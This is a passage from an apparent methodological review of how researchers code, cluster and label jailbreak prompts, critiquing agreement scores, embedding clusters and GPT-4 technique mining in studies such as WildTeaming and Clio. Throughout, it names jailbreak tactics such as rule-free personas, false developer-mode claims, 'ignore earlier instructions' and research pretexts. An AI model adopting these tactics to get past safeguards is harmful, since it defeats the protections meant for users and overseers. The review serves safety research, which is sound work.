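Venkateshmurthy also wrote a program that applied the finished categories by fixed rules. Its labels agreed with his at a kappa of 0.64, which suggests the categories are clear enough to apply mechanically. But the program contained the rules he had used to settle disagreements, so he rightly doesn't present the figure as a substitute for agreement between people.

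A shared list doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two annotators for *Why2Speak* (2026) used the same list of intervention types to sort 120 items. One used "synthesis and reframing" 16 times and the other 36 times, and kappa was only 0.23 even after excluding items that either had marked as "none". The study attributes the low agreement to the scheme, not to the automatic classifier it was also testing. Angulo and colleagues sent both coders an identical clarification of a troublesome item. Both changed how they coded it, but 18 disagreements remained, ten of them about whether the item applied to the document at all.

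Coarser categories usually raise agreement, because many disagreements are between similar categories. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), pairs of language models reached kappas of 0.38 to 0.54 on 41 persuasion strategies and 0.44 to 0.62 when those strategies were merged into broader groups. A score of 0.6 on 41 categories may therefore be harder to reach than 0.8 on five categories.

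### Does interpretive coding need a score?

Some qualitative researchers think these scores are the wrong test for open coding. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, argue that researchers create themes by interpreting the material rather than finding them there. If there is no single correct code, two thoughtful readers may differ without either being wrong. A high score might then only mean that the team had trained its coders to read the same way. Aiming for a high score could also push a team towards shallow categories, since "mentions a character" is easier to agree on than "shifts the blame to a character".

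The case for scores is strongest in content analysis, where researchers sort texts to count them. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, holds that other people must be able to reproduce such data by following the same instructions. If they can't, the counts may reflect the coder as much as the texts. Readers also can't see a coder's reasoning for each prompt, so without a score they must trust the labels.

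Venkateshmurthy publishes an agreement score of 0.34 but says that a score in this range is expected when people code freely and divide the material unevenly. He leaves a second round, with human coders using a fixed codebook, to future work. Publishing a poor score is commendable, but if low agreement is expected, it's hard to see what score would have counted against the categories.

How much agreement matters when coding jailbreak prompts depends on what a team does with its codes. Inie and colleagues make no claim about how common each strategy is, so it matters little that only one person coded their last 13 interviews. Liu and colleagues went straight from open coding to percentages. Their ten patterns could be presented as one team's interpretation of the prompts, but the claim that 97.44% of prompts involve pretending is a measurement, and it needs evidence that other people would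 classify the prompts the same way.

### Agreement on the wrong categories

*JailMeter* concludes from its kappa of 0.86 that its criterion is objective, but the score shows only that three people applied the criterion in much the same way. Two coders who sorted prompts by whether they had more than 300 words would reach a kappa of 1, but the result would not be a classification of techniques. Coders could also agree on less obviously useless categories if they had the same training or the same misunderstanding of how jailbreaks work.

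A team can also raise agreement by changing the categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) includes this step in building a list of AI agent failures. Four language models label a few records, and if their average kappa is below 0.75, the program merges, adds or relabels categories and repeats the labelling, for up to five rounds. This can repair vague definitions, but it can also remove an important distinction because it is hard to apply.

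Merging categories can raise raw agreement, but kappa partly corrects for this because merging also raises the agreement expected by chance. Suppose Yu and colleagues had merged role play with virtual AI simulation. Kappa would have fallen from 0.87 to about 0.76 if none of the estimated 37 disagreements had been between those two categories, and risen to 1 if all of them had been. In either case, the merged category would hold 359 of the 448 prompts, and the codebook would no longer distinguish a human character from an imaginary AI.

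Agreement within each team also can't show which of two rival schemes is better. Coders might learn to apply Rao and colleagues' linguistic levels as consistently as Yu and colleagues' categories, although the two schemes divide the prompts differently. A team using Yu and colleagues' codebook and a team using Giarrusso and colleagues' could each reach 0.9 among its own coders and still disagree about whether prompt E, the research pretext, belongs with role play. Similarity between schemes is a different kind of evidence. Inie and colleagues describe their categories, which came from interviews, as comparable to those that Liu and colleagues drew from collected texts, which is some reason to think that neither team simply invented its categories.

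## What happens when prompts are compared by meaning?

Edit distance does not group prompt C with A and B because C shares their idea but not their wording. Researchers compare embeddings of the prompts to put all three in one group.

### From text to numbers

An encoder, the neural network that produces embeddings, usually gives each text a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Its developers train it on pairs of texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Each list is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

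cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two lists. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. Cosine similarity is 1 if two texts point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

The individual numbers in a real embedding have no readable meaning, so this example uses an invented embedding with four numbers, for research pretext, change of language, chemistry and fraud. Subject counts twice as much as technique. Prompt E, which uses a research pretext to ask a chemistry question, is (1, 0, 2, 0), and F, which asks the same question in another language, is (0, 1, 2, 0). Prompts G and H are about fraud. G uses a research pretext and is (1, 0, 0, 2), while H changes the language and is (0, 1, 0, 2). E and F, which share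 a subject, have a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8. E and G, which share a technique, have a similarity of 0.2, and E and H, which share neither, have a similarity of 0.

Which prompts count as similar depends on how the encoder was trained. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, retrained an encoder to move harmful texts closer to one another and away from benign ones. That suits a detector, but it does not train the encoder to separate one harmful technique from another.

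### Forming the groups

Researchers can group prompts by building a network in which links join prompts with similar embeddings. *Graph-based data clustering via multiscale community detection* (Liu and Barahona, 2019) describes two simple kinds of network. The first links every pair of texts closer than a chosen distance, and the second links each text to a chosen number of its nearest neighbours. Community detection then splits the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

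The researcher doesn't have to fix the number of groups, but both networks are very sensitive to the chosen value, especially when some texts are packed together and others are scattered. Jailbreak prompts are like this, with many near-copies of DAN and many one-off stories. Liu and Barahona recommend a cutoff that adapts to how crowded each area is. They also run community detection at many levels of detail and keep groupings that are stable over a wide range. In an artificial dataset, they found divisions into both three large groups and nine small ones.

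In k-means, the researcher first chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The result depends on where the centres start, so Qiu and Li use ten different starts. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (2024) uses the "elbow" method to choose k. The texts always get closer to their centres as k rises, so the researcher looks for the point after which adding groups brings them only slightly closer. That study tried one to ten groups and chose four.

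HDBSCAN finds regions that are denser than their surroundings. It links texts at every distance cutoff, from strict to loose, and keeps the groups that last over a wide range of cutoffs. According to *ClusTop* (2023), the main settings are the measure of distance and the smallest size that counts as a group. HDBSCAN determines the number of groups itself and labels texts outside them as noise.

HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size matters a great deal for jailbreak prompts. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, ran HDBSCAN twice on users' opening messages. It set the minimum at 1% of the texts to get broad topics and 0.5% to get narrow ones, but never below ten. For the 1,405 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, those rules would give minimums of 14 and ten. Their edit-distance method produced 131 groups, about 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts. If the same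 small groups appeared in an embedding, HDBSCAN would discard them as noise at either setting.

| Method | What the researcher sets | What happens to an outlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network with a distance cutoff | The cutoff | It stays alone, as a group of one |
| Network of nearest neighbours | The number of neighbours | It joins a group, however distant |
| K-means | The number of groups | It joins the group with the nearest centre |
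| HDBSCAN | The smallest group size | It becomes noise |

Forcing outliers into groups makes families look larger and less coherent, but leaving them out can leave the study with only a fraction of its material. When Damianakis and Psounis ran HDBSCAN on their injection templates, it marked 7%, 70% or 81% of them as noise, depending on the encoder and its instructions. Some researchers assign the noise to groups afterwards, as in *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026), but this gives up the main advantage of a noise label.

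Researchers often shorten the embeddings before running HDBSCAN, because distances in hundreds of dimensions tend to become alike, which makes dense regions hard to find. The usual program, UMAP, records which texts are near neighbours and arranges them in fewer dimensions so that neighbours stay close. UMAP adds more settings to choose. *Indicative Summarization of Long Discussions* (2023) reduced its embeddings to ten dimensions and let the points lie as close together as possible, to make groups easier to separate. It also used 30 neighbours instead of the default 15, because fine local detail is more sensitive to noise.

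A two-dimensional UMAP plot is useful for looking at a collection but risky for forming families. UMAP mainly keeps neighbours together, so a wide gap between two groups in the plot doesn't necessarily mean that their texts are very different. *PRISM-X* used two dimensions for its plots and 20 for its clusters.

### Grouping by topic instead of technique

In the invented embedding, any of these methods would probably group the prompts by request, putting E with F and G with H. That embedding was built to give extra weight to the subject, but real encoders also respond strongly to subject. *The Art of the Jailbreak* describes clustering plain harmful requests with a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and concludes that the clusters support its hand-made list of cyberattack types. These requests had no jailbreak technique added, so the clusters can only support a classification of subjects. A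 request still has the same subject after someone puts it into a template.

Such groups are easy to mistake for kinds of attack. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* presents its four clusters as types of attack, with names chosen after inspecting the prompts. The prompts come from a collection that Anthropic made by having people try to provoke harmful answers. One prompt simply asks for help committing a crime, so an encoder has little besides the topic to represent.

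The payload matters less in a long prompt. Many encoders average over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and a 15-token question makes up less than 3% of a 555-token prompt. But the story's setting can then separate prompts that use the same tactic. A pirate captain and a ruthless chemist may both be characters without rules, yet a prompt about the pirate could end up among sea stories and one about the chemist near E and F.

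*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that leaves the grouping to a person. The tool embeds all of a user's messages in a conversation as one text with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, then uses UMAP to place the conversations on a flat map. It adds 666 known jailbreak prompts for comparison, draws contours around dense areas and labels those areas with typical keywords. The person using the tool draws a rectangle around an area that looks interesting and reads what is inside.

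In one case study, a safety researcher filtered LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million chatbot conversations, down to 399 English conversations with GPT-4 that a moderation program had flagged. The researcher noticed an area labelled "content-mature-write-discretion", where many conversations had similar openings. The label describes what users wanted, but the shared openings suggest copying, so the family could be based on similar requests or on copied text. Jin and colleagues evaluated the tool through two case studies and interviews with nine experts. These studies and interviews can show whether the map helps people find jailbreaks, but they don't test whether neighbours on the map use the same technique.

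### Shen and colleagues' map

Shen and colleagues also tested whether jailbreak prompts differ in meaning from ordinary ones. They embedded both kinds with all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which produces 384 numbers per text, and used UMAP to reduce these to a two-dimensional map. Most jailbreak prompts landed near ordinary prompts in an area of the map that the software labelled "game-player-user-story". The researchers read those ordinary prompts and found that many were requests for ChatGPT to play a character.

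They concluded that a detector based on meaning would struggle to separate the two. The map also suggests that an encoder can detect role play, which gives some support for putting A and C together. But the encoder apparently doesn't distinguish a character in a harmless game from one meant to get past the safeguards, and the map reveals little about how the jailbreak prompts differ from one another.

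A simpler explanation for the overlap may be that long prompts were cut short. Encoders have a maximum input length, and the software usually drops any text beyond it without warning. The public description of all-MiniLM-L12-v2 gives a default limit of 256 tokens, while the settings file supplied with it gives 128. Jailbreak prompts in this collection average 555 tokens. Unless the researchers split up long prompts, which their account of the map doesn't mention, the encoder would have used less than half of an average prompt, and perhaps less than a quarter. These shares are rough because programs count tokens differently.

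Truncation removes the end of a prompt. Many role-play prompts introduce a character first and only later explain which rules the character ignores. If the encoder received only the opening, a jailbreak could look much like an ordinary game. Two prompts with the same copied opening would get identical embeddings even if everything after it differed. Prompt D would lose one of its two techniques if the claim about developer mode came late in the text. Truncation could also help by accident if it removed the payload, which users often put at the end.

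Long conversations are more likely to be truncated. JailbreakHunter joins all the user's messages before embedding them, and its encoder has a default limit of 384 tokens. If an attack builds up over many turns, the turns that matter could easily be cut off. Damianakis and Psounis avoided truncation by using an encoder with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

### Taking the topic out

The most direct remedy is to replace the payload with a placeholder before embedding the text. In the invented example, this removes the last two numbers. E and G become identical, as do F and H, and the two pairs have nothing in common. Damianakis and Psounis had a practical reason to do this, because 2,000 of their templates came from the Agent Security Bench benchmark, which put each of 400 requests into five different wrappers. With the requests left in, the templates could have been grouped by request, into 400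 groups of five.

A placeholder doesn't remove every trace of the request. Those templates still contained the names of software tools, each of which belonged to one request. The method also fails when the story itself is the request, as in many of the prompts that Piet and colleagues examined.

Damianakis and Psounis therefore also used an encoder that accepts instructions, and told it to represent "the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task". They ran k-means with 33 groups, to match the number of techniques in their labels, and compared the groups with the labels a language model had given the templates. Their main score, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 for a random match and 1 for a perfect one. Over five runs, the instruction raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.51.

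Most of this gain came from Agent Security Bench. Without its templates, the instruction raised the score only from 0.33 to 0.37, and grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.32. The instructed encoder still came first, as the researchers say, but its lead shrank from 0.17 to 0.04.

The groups also followed the style of each source. Within a benchmark, two templates with identical techniques shared a group 48% of the time, compared with 9% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with identical techniques shared a group 0.2% of the time, compared with 5% for pairs picked at random. If the same is true of jailbreak prompts, clusters from a mixed collection may partly reflect whether a prompt came from Reddit or Discord.

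Another remedy is to embed only part of the prompt. *JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sentences of jailbreak prompts into eight types, including scene introductions, character descriptions, tasks, and placeholders for the question. In prompts classed as character role play, 81 of 530 sentences set the scene and 208 described the character. The paper used these types to study how each part affects a model, but someone could also embed the character descriptions alone. This would remove the payload and much of the setting, although a description of a pirate captain, for example, would probably still mention ships.

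A researcher can also embed a short description of the technique instead of the prompt, as *WILDTEAMING at Scale* does with definitions of tactics. If the descriptions are good, this removes the prompt's topic almost completely, but the clusters then depend on the person or model that wrote the descriptions.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) records a model's activations, the numbers inside the network, for a harmful request with and without a jailbreak. It then subtracts one set from the other to remove the effect of the request, so the difference shows mainly what the jailbreak changed. When plotted, these differences clustered by type of jailbreak. Even strings that a program had generated separately for each request, and that make no sense to a human reader, formed a cluster, so similar wording can't be the whole explanation. However, the types were fixed in advance, and most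 consisted of one template used with many requests, so the clusters are weaker evidence that differently worded templates with the same technique would cluster together. Some related types lay close together in the Vicuna models, but the pattern was less clear in two other models.

### What the silhouette score measures

Researchers often use the silhouette score to choose the number of groups or to argue that their groups are real. For each text, *a* is its average distance to the other texts in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. The score is

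silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A text's silhouette score is close to 1 when the text fits its group well, about 0 when it lies between two groups, and negative when it is closer to another group. The score for the whole collection is the average over all texts. Qiu and Li calculated this average for every number of groups from 4 to 12 and used the number with the highest average.

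Of the four invented prompts, E is 0.2 from F, 0.8 from G and 1 from H. Grouping the prompts by topic, with two on chemistry and two on fraud, gives E an *a* of 0.2 and a *b* of 0.9, so its silhouette is 0.78. Grouping them by technique, with two research pretexts and two changes of language, gives E an *a* of 0.8 and a *b* of 0.6, so its silhouette is −0.25. The other three prompts have the same scores as E under each grouping. The silhouette is much higher for topic because the distances already reflect topic. If the payloads were removed, grouping by technique would score 1, the maximum.

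A high silhouette can also come from leaving out the difficult texts. Damianakis and Psounis tried 12 combinations of encoder and clustering method. The one with the highest silhouette, 0.40, agreed least with the technique labels, scoring 0.01 on the adjusted measure. It was an HDBSCAN run that had discarded 81% of the templates. Among the nine combinations that kept every template and formed 33 groups, the one with the highest silhouette also agreed best with the labels, but its silhouette was only 0.12, so its groups were barely separated. The researchers had also removed the payloads first, so this result doesn't show that a higher silhouette would indicate better grouping by technique in whole prompts.

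A researcher needs information from outside the embedding to tell whether prompts were grouped by technique or by topic. One test is whether prompts with the same technique but different requests, such as E and G, share a group more often than prompts with the same request but different techniques, such as E and F. The texts Liu and colleagues built from their templates and questions would suit this test well, because every template appears with every question and already has technique labels.

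## How do language models find techniques that no list contains?

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, can find and define the techniques in thousands of prompts. The researchers wanted a varied stock of techniques for generating test prompts and safety training data, so missing a technique probably worried them more than counting one twice.

### Choosing the prompts

"WildTeaming at Scale" draws on two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had not been told to attack the chatbots. It uses single-exchange conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged either the prompt or the answer. Flagged answers are included because the tool sometimes misses a well-disguised prompt but may still detect the harmful answer.

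Many flagged prompts are plain requests with no technique. To remove these, the researchers sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept only the prompts whose answers a safety classifier labelled harmful. This left 16,854 prompts, 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat.

The filter is rather crude. It keeps a plain request if Tulu2 answers it, and removes a jailbreak prompt if its technique fails on Tulu2, for example because a small model can't decode a cipher that a larger one can. Techniques that unfold over several turns can't appear at all.

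The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and wrote a starting list of 35 techniques, each with a short definition. The list includes giving the model a personality, telling it to ignore earlier instructions, dictating the start of its answer, and replacing harmful words with code words. The entries vary considerably in breadth. One covers putting the request into a detailed context, while conversations, play scripts and two data formats each have their own entry. Some entries, such as asking politely, would hardly count as techniques elsewhere.

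### From prompts to techniques

GPT-4 first wrote out the plain request inside each prompt. It then received that request, the full prompt and the starting list, and had to name the techniques that turned the request into the prompt. Both texts share the payload, so comparing them directs the model towards what the user added.

GPT-4 had to quote a passage showing each technique and explain how the technique worked there. It could also name new techniques, with a one-sentence definition for each, but only if the list had nothing similar.

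For the invented prompt D, with its rule-free character and its claim about developer mode, GPT-4 might return something like this:

| Passage in D | Technique | Where it comes from | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the character | Assigned personality | Starting list | Giving the model traits that favour a harmful answer |
| Statement that the character ignores rules | Enforced rule-breaking | Starting list | Telling the model to break the rules on its use |
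| Claim about developer mode | False developer mode | New | Pretending that a special mode has removed the restrictions |

The table doesn't include D's own request. The researchers grouped mentions instead of prompts, where a mention is one technique found in one prompt. D's first mention can join similar ones from A, B and C, while its last can join other claims about developer mode. If a family is all the prompts with a mention in the same group, D belongs to three families.

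### Merging the definitions

GPT-4 produced 105,438 mentions, or 6.26 per prompt. It apparently worked from the same starting list each time and couldn't look up the names it had given techniques in earlier prompts, so many new techniques must have received several names. The researchers therefore embedded the definitions and clustered them with a threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters.

They clustered definitions because they had noticed that techniques with very different names could have the same definition. A technique called "false developer mode" in one prompt might be called "system override claim" in another. A name of two or three words also gives an encoder little information.

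The paper doesn't say what the threshold measures. It is presumably the cosine similarity between embeddings, because the paper elsewhere treats two attacks as different if that similarity is below 0.75 (an angle of more than about 41 degrees). The paper also doesn't give the rule for joining definitions into clusters, which could matter a lot. If a definition joins a cluster when it is close enough to any one member, two definitions that each have a similarity of 0.75 to a third would share a cluster, even though their similarity to each other could be as low as 2 × 0.75² − 1, or 0.125.

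The paper prints five clusters as examples. The seven definitions in one cluster fit together well, since they all describe presenting the request as make-believe. Another cluster, for role play as a rule-breaking entity, also includes threatening the model's existence. A threat isn't role play, and the researchers list "threat of termination" separately when they compare techniques. A definition about forcing the model into a harmful role is in a cluster about direct commands rather than the role-play cluster. A stricter threshold might remove the threat from the role-play cluster, but it would also separate more near-synonyms. A looser threshold would group more near-synonyms together, but it might also add more unrelated techniques to the same cluster.

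The definitions also reintroduce some of the topic. In the cluster for euphemisms, three of the five definitions mention sex. A request for explicit content and a request for malware could end up in different clusters even if both used euphemisms, because GPT-4 described what the euphemisms hid.

The totals for the two collections suggest that many clusters are tiny. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 2,526 clusters and WildChat has 3,903, which add up to 6,429, but the combined total is 5,688. If all three counts come from one clustering, only 741 clusters, or 13%, contain mentions from both collections. Users of the two chatbots probably didn't differ that much in their methods. But a cluster with a single mention can only come from one collection, so many such clusters would explain the small overlap. The researchers used only the 500 most frequent clusters, fewer than 9% of the total, to generate training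 prompts.

### How the instructions steer the model

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists the 15 most common techniques, and 13 of them closely match entries on the starting list. The two exceptions are using a fictitious scenario, the most common technique at 15.5%, and treating a character as an object, at 4.1%.

Perhaps 200 prompts were enough to reveal most of the common techniques. But GPT-4 also had those definitions and instructions not to add anything similar, so it may have used them even where they fitted loosely. The paper doesn't report a second run with a different starting list or no list, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

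It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of all mentions or shares of prompts. The 15 figures add up to 77%. If they are shares of mentions, the thousands of other clusters account for less than a quarter of the total. If they are shares of prompts, the 15 techniques make up only about 12% of mentions, since the average prompt has more than six mentions. The second reading fits better with the paper's statement that the top 20 clusters are a small fraction of all techniques.

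The instructions included one worked example, which probably also influenced the results. A user asks for abusive emails and claims that they are for research. The sample answer lists five techniques in a few sentences, three from the list and two new ones. It counts the good cause, the role of research assistant and the assurance about ethical guidelines separately, where a human coder might see a single research pretext. After seeing this, GPT-4 would tend to divide other prompts just as finely. The example also breaks one of the rules it is meant to illustrate, because it gives no quotation for the fifth technique.

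A technique counts as "new" here if GPT-4 didn't match it to the starting list, so researchers may already know about it. The paper presents opening with a content warning and hiding harm in humour as examples of techniques not systematically documented before, but Yu and colleagues already had a pattern for joking pretexts. Other discoveries look more original, such as a false claim that the people affected have consented, or a story in which the user is the model's superior officer.

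### Techniques that may not be there

The researchers told GPT-4 to be exhaustive but not to fabricate irrelevant techniques. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have fully followed the second instruction. When the researchers ran the same extraction on 500 prompts from each of three collections used for safety training, it found 1.82 techniques per prompt in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a collection they describe as mainly plain harmful requests.

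The researchers take the low figures for these collections as a sign that existing training data isn't adversarial enough. That may be true, but a plain request should contain no techniques, so some of the 1.82 are probably false positives. The starting list includes polite requests, so the word "please" might be enough to count as a technique. Subtracting 1.82 from 6.26 wouldn't correct the main result, because longer prompts give the model more text to mislabel.

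Neither the main account of the mining nor its appendix describes a human check of the techniques. The appendix gives examples, charts and a word cloud, but no estimate of how many techniques a person would confirm. People did annotate data for other parts of the project, judging whether prompts were harmful.

A program can test whether each quoted passage occurs in the prompt, but a person has to judge whether the passage shows a technique. At 6.26 techniques per prompt, a sample of 300 prompts, the size that Damianakis and Psounis used for their own check, would contain nearly 1,900 mentions. Checking these by hand would be tedious but feasible. The checker would also need to search the prompts for techniques that GPT-4 had missed.

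Someone could also test the extraction on prompts the researchers generated as training data. To make these, the researchers had language models work two to seven of the mined techniques into a plain request. The test would compare the extracted techniques with those the models were given, though imperfectly, because the models sometimes left out a technique that didn't suit the request.

*The Art of the Jailbreak* did apply the extraction instructions to these generated prompts, using a fine-tuned model, but to collect techniques for new attacks. Most of the techniques it collected therefore probably come from the earlier pool, so it would be a mistake to count the two pools as independent discoveries. Its worked example lists the same three techniques (forceful language, deceptive framing and a dictated opening) that *WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists for a very similar prompt.

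### Keeping a running list

Later systems are designed to avoid defining the same technique repeatedly. In *ASTRA* (2025), a model compares each prompt's core strategy with a growing library and adds a definition only if the strategy is new.

A growing library should reduce near-synonyms, but the techniques in it then depend on the order in which the model reads the prompts. If the model read A first and defined a technique as "using a fictional character without rules", it would probably file C and part of D under that technique. If it read D first, it might define the technique as "using a character in developer mode", and A would then need a new entry. Asking only for the core strategy also brings back the single-label problem, since D has two strategies.

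Even when new tactics are added to the list during labelling, the starting list still influences the result. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), six of the eight most common tactics at the end were on the starting list, and the two new ones, "progressive context anchoring" and "incremental context framing", seem to mean nearly the same thing.

### Clustering first and naming afterwards

Researchers can also group the prompts first and name the groups afterwards. Galtea, a company that tests AI systems, ran k-means on sentence embeddings of adversarial prompts and got six categories of attack. Embedding the prompts directly is simple, but it has the problems with topic and source described in the previous section.

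Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, add a summary before the clustering. Clio is a system that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the raw conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done.
2. Clio embeds the answers and groups them with k-means.
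3. A model looks at sample conversations from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, using further clustering and more instructions to a model.

The main difference from the GPT-4 pipeline is that Clio's model names groups that already exist, whereas GPT-4 names and defines the techniques in each prompt before any grouping. Clio has no starting list of techniques to bias the result, but the question in its first step can bias it in a similar way. A question about the user's task would put E with F, because both ask about chemistry. A question about how the user tries to get past the safeguards might put D with A, B and C. K-means would still put D in only one group, so D's claim about developer mode could be lost in a family of role-play prompts.

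Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it recovered the right broad category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Recovering topics is a different task from recognising techniques, so this result is only weak evidence of how well Clio would sort jailbreak prompts. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

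In the closest published use on jailbreaks, Clio found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexual role play. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. The prompts were probably copied from one template, so they share an origin as well as a request. Clio can still detect copies that a search for identical text would miss, and the researchers report that several of the abusive clusters used formats that would evade such a search.

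Tamkin and colleagues warn that a name written after clustering may be too broad or may not fit every member of the cluster. The model that writes the name reads only a sample of the prompts, so it can easily miss an uncommon technique. If five of 100 prompts in a cluster use such a technique and the model reads ten chosen at random, there is a 58% chance that it reads none of the five. Several clusters may also have near-synonymous names that describe the same behaviour.

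Rare techniques are the hardest to find this way. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Anthropic doesn't apply these minimums in its safety investigations, but Clio still depends on patterns across many conversations, and its developers say it isn't useful for finding a single extreme case. GPT-4's prompt-by-prompt extraction can record a technique that occurs only once, but such a technique is difficult to tell from a mistake by the model.

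## How reliably do language models assign prompts to a given list?

With a finished codebook, a language model only has to assign each prompt to one of the existing categories. For each prompt, a program sends the model the categories and their definitions, a few worked examples, the text to classify and the required answer format, which may be a single word. Researchers often send the same instructions to several models and keep the category chosen most often. People then label a sample to check the result, ideally without seeing the models' answers.

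Voting is straightforward if each prompt gets one category. In a multi-label scheme, researchers have to count the votes for each label separately, which can produce a combination that no model assigned. Suppose one model assigns role play and developer mode, another assigns role play and a research pretext, and a third assigns developer mode and a research pretext. Each label gets two of the three votes, so the prompt gets all three labels.

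### A choice between two categories

Models agree most when the list is short and the difference between categories is visible in the request. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba labelled 3,133 prompts as requests for either code or security knowledge. All five received the same two definitions and eight examples, and each prompt got the label that at least three models chose. Agreement between the models, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.876.

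The researchers deliberately kept the choice simple. Agreement was lower in a pilot that also offered "mixed" and "unclear" as categories, and most of the disagreement was about which prompts were mixed. Without that category, mixed prompts have to count as either code or knowledge.

The overall score also combines easy and difficult material. Two of the four source collections contained only requests for code, so kappa is uninformative for them. Kappa was 0.942 for the third and 0.775 for CySecBench, a set of cybersecurity prompts that supplied 1,820 of the 3,133 texts and most of the borderline cases. Agreement on similar material is likely to be closer to 0.78 than to the overall 0.88.

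### Prompts missing from the score

The kappa of 0.876 leaves out the 645 prompts (about a fifth of the total) for which at least one model returned an error or an answer the program couldn't read. Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed on 430 prompts and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 234, while Zhipu's GLM-5 failed on only one.

Gaps like these inflate agreement if models tend to fail on the prompts they would have disagreed about. Of the 2,488 prompts with five usable labels, 2,170 were unanimous, 194 split four to one and 124 split three to two. Kappa for the whole collection would be about 0.65 if all 645 missing prompts had split three to two, and about 0.90 if all had been unanimous. The true figure could be near the higher one, because a model might refuse the most blatant requests for malware, which are also the easiest to classify. The study counts refusals, technical failures and unreadable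 answers together, so the direction of the error is unknown.

GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, which left only three prompts unlabelled between them, allow a rough check of the headline agreement figure. Qwen3-Coder-Next classed 1,853 prompts as code and GLM-5 only 1,467, so they must have disagreed on more than 380, and kappa between them can't be higher than about 0.76. These two models may disagree unusually often, but their labels are the most complete in the study and show lower agreement than the headline figure.

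Some of the other agreement counts look too high. The study reports that GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen3-Coder-Next agreed on 2,935 prompts, but GPT-5.3-Codex gave a usable label for only 2,899. The program may have counted some missing labels as agreement. The study also states that every prompt reached three votes, but its breakdown includes prompts decided by two votes to one.

Krippendorff's alpha would be a better score here because it allows for missing labels, but it can't show whether a model that failed to label a prompt would have disagreed with the others. A team could have people label some of the 645 prompts and publish the best and worst cases alongside the main score.

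### Fourteen categories of cyberattack

In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) had six small open models sort 125 plain requests into a longer list of 14 categories, such as malware, phishing and password cracking. The researchers combined each request with 912 sets of tactics, which produced 114,000 jailbreak prompts. Each prompt received the label of the request inside it, so all 114,000 labels come from classifying 125 requests.

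The overall Fleiss' kappa was only 0.053, but this figure means very little because the researchers calculated it after recoding each vote as agreeing or disagreeing with the prompt's winning label.

Suppose that on every prompt, five of the six models had picked the same category, which most people would call good agreement. After recoding, every prompt has five votes for "agree" and one for "disagree". Ten of the 15 possible pairs of votes match, so observed agreement is 0.667. Expected agreement is (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.722, so kappa is −0.2. It would also be −0.2 if the winning label had received four votes every time, or three every time. The recoded score rises only when the size of the winning vote varies from prompt to prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the models chose the same categories.

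Hossain and colleagues attribute the low total partly to the large number of categories, but after recoding there are only two. They say they used the same method to score individual categories, which range from 0.37 for malware to 0.80. These scores fit a different calculation, in which each vote is either for the category or for anything else. Password cracking, for example, scores 0.7991, which is exactly the result if one prompt out of 186 got five votes for password cracking and no other prompt got any. Privilege escalation scores 0.5986, which matches a single prompt with four votes.

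An ordinary kappa for the whole list would be a weighted average of category scores calculated this way, so it would probably lie between 0.37 and 0.80. It could be lower if the "Other" category, whose score the researchers don't give, was much worse. The models agreed far better than 0.053 suggests, but the high scores for small categories are weak evidence because at least two depend on one prompt each.

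### Comparing the models with experts

Two experts then audited 300 prompts, by the paper's count. Half had five or six votes for the winning label and half had three. The experts agreed with each other on 72.6% of the prompts. The models' label matched one expert's 54.2% of the time and the other's 64.8%. Where the experts agreed, the models' label matched theirs 71.1% of the time.

The 71.1% doesn't support Hossain and colleagues' conclusion that models can reliably replace expert judgement when they are unanimous. It covers the prompts on which the *experts* were unanimous, including some where only half of the models had chosen the winning label. Testing the conclusion requires knowing how often the experts accepted a label that all six models had chosen. The audit also left out prompts with four votes, so none of these percentages estimates accuracy for the whole collection.

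The results differ greatly between categories. The request counts in the table are estimates, calculated by dividing the size of each category by 912, the number of prompts per request.
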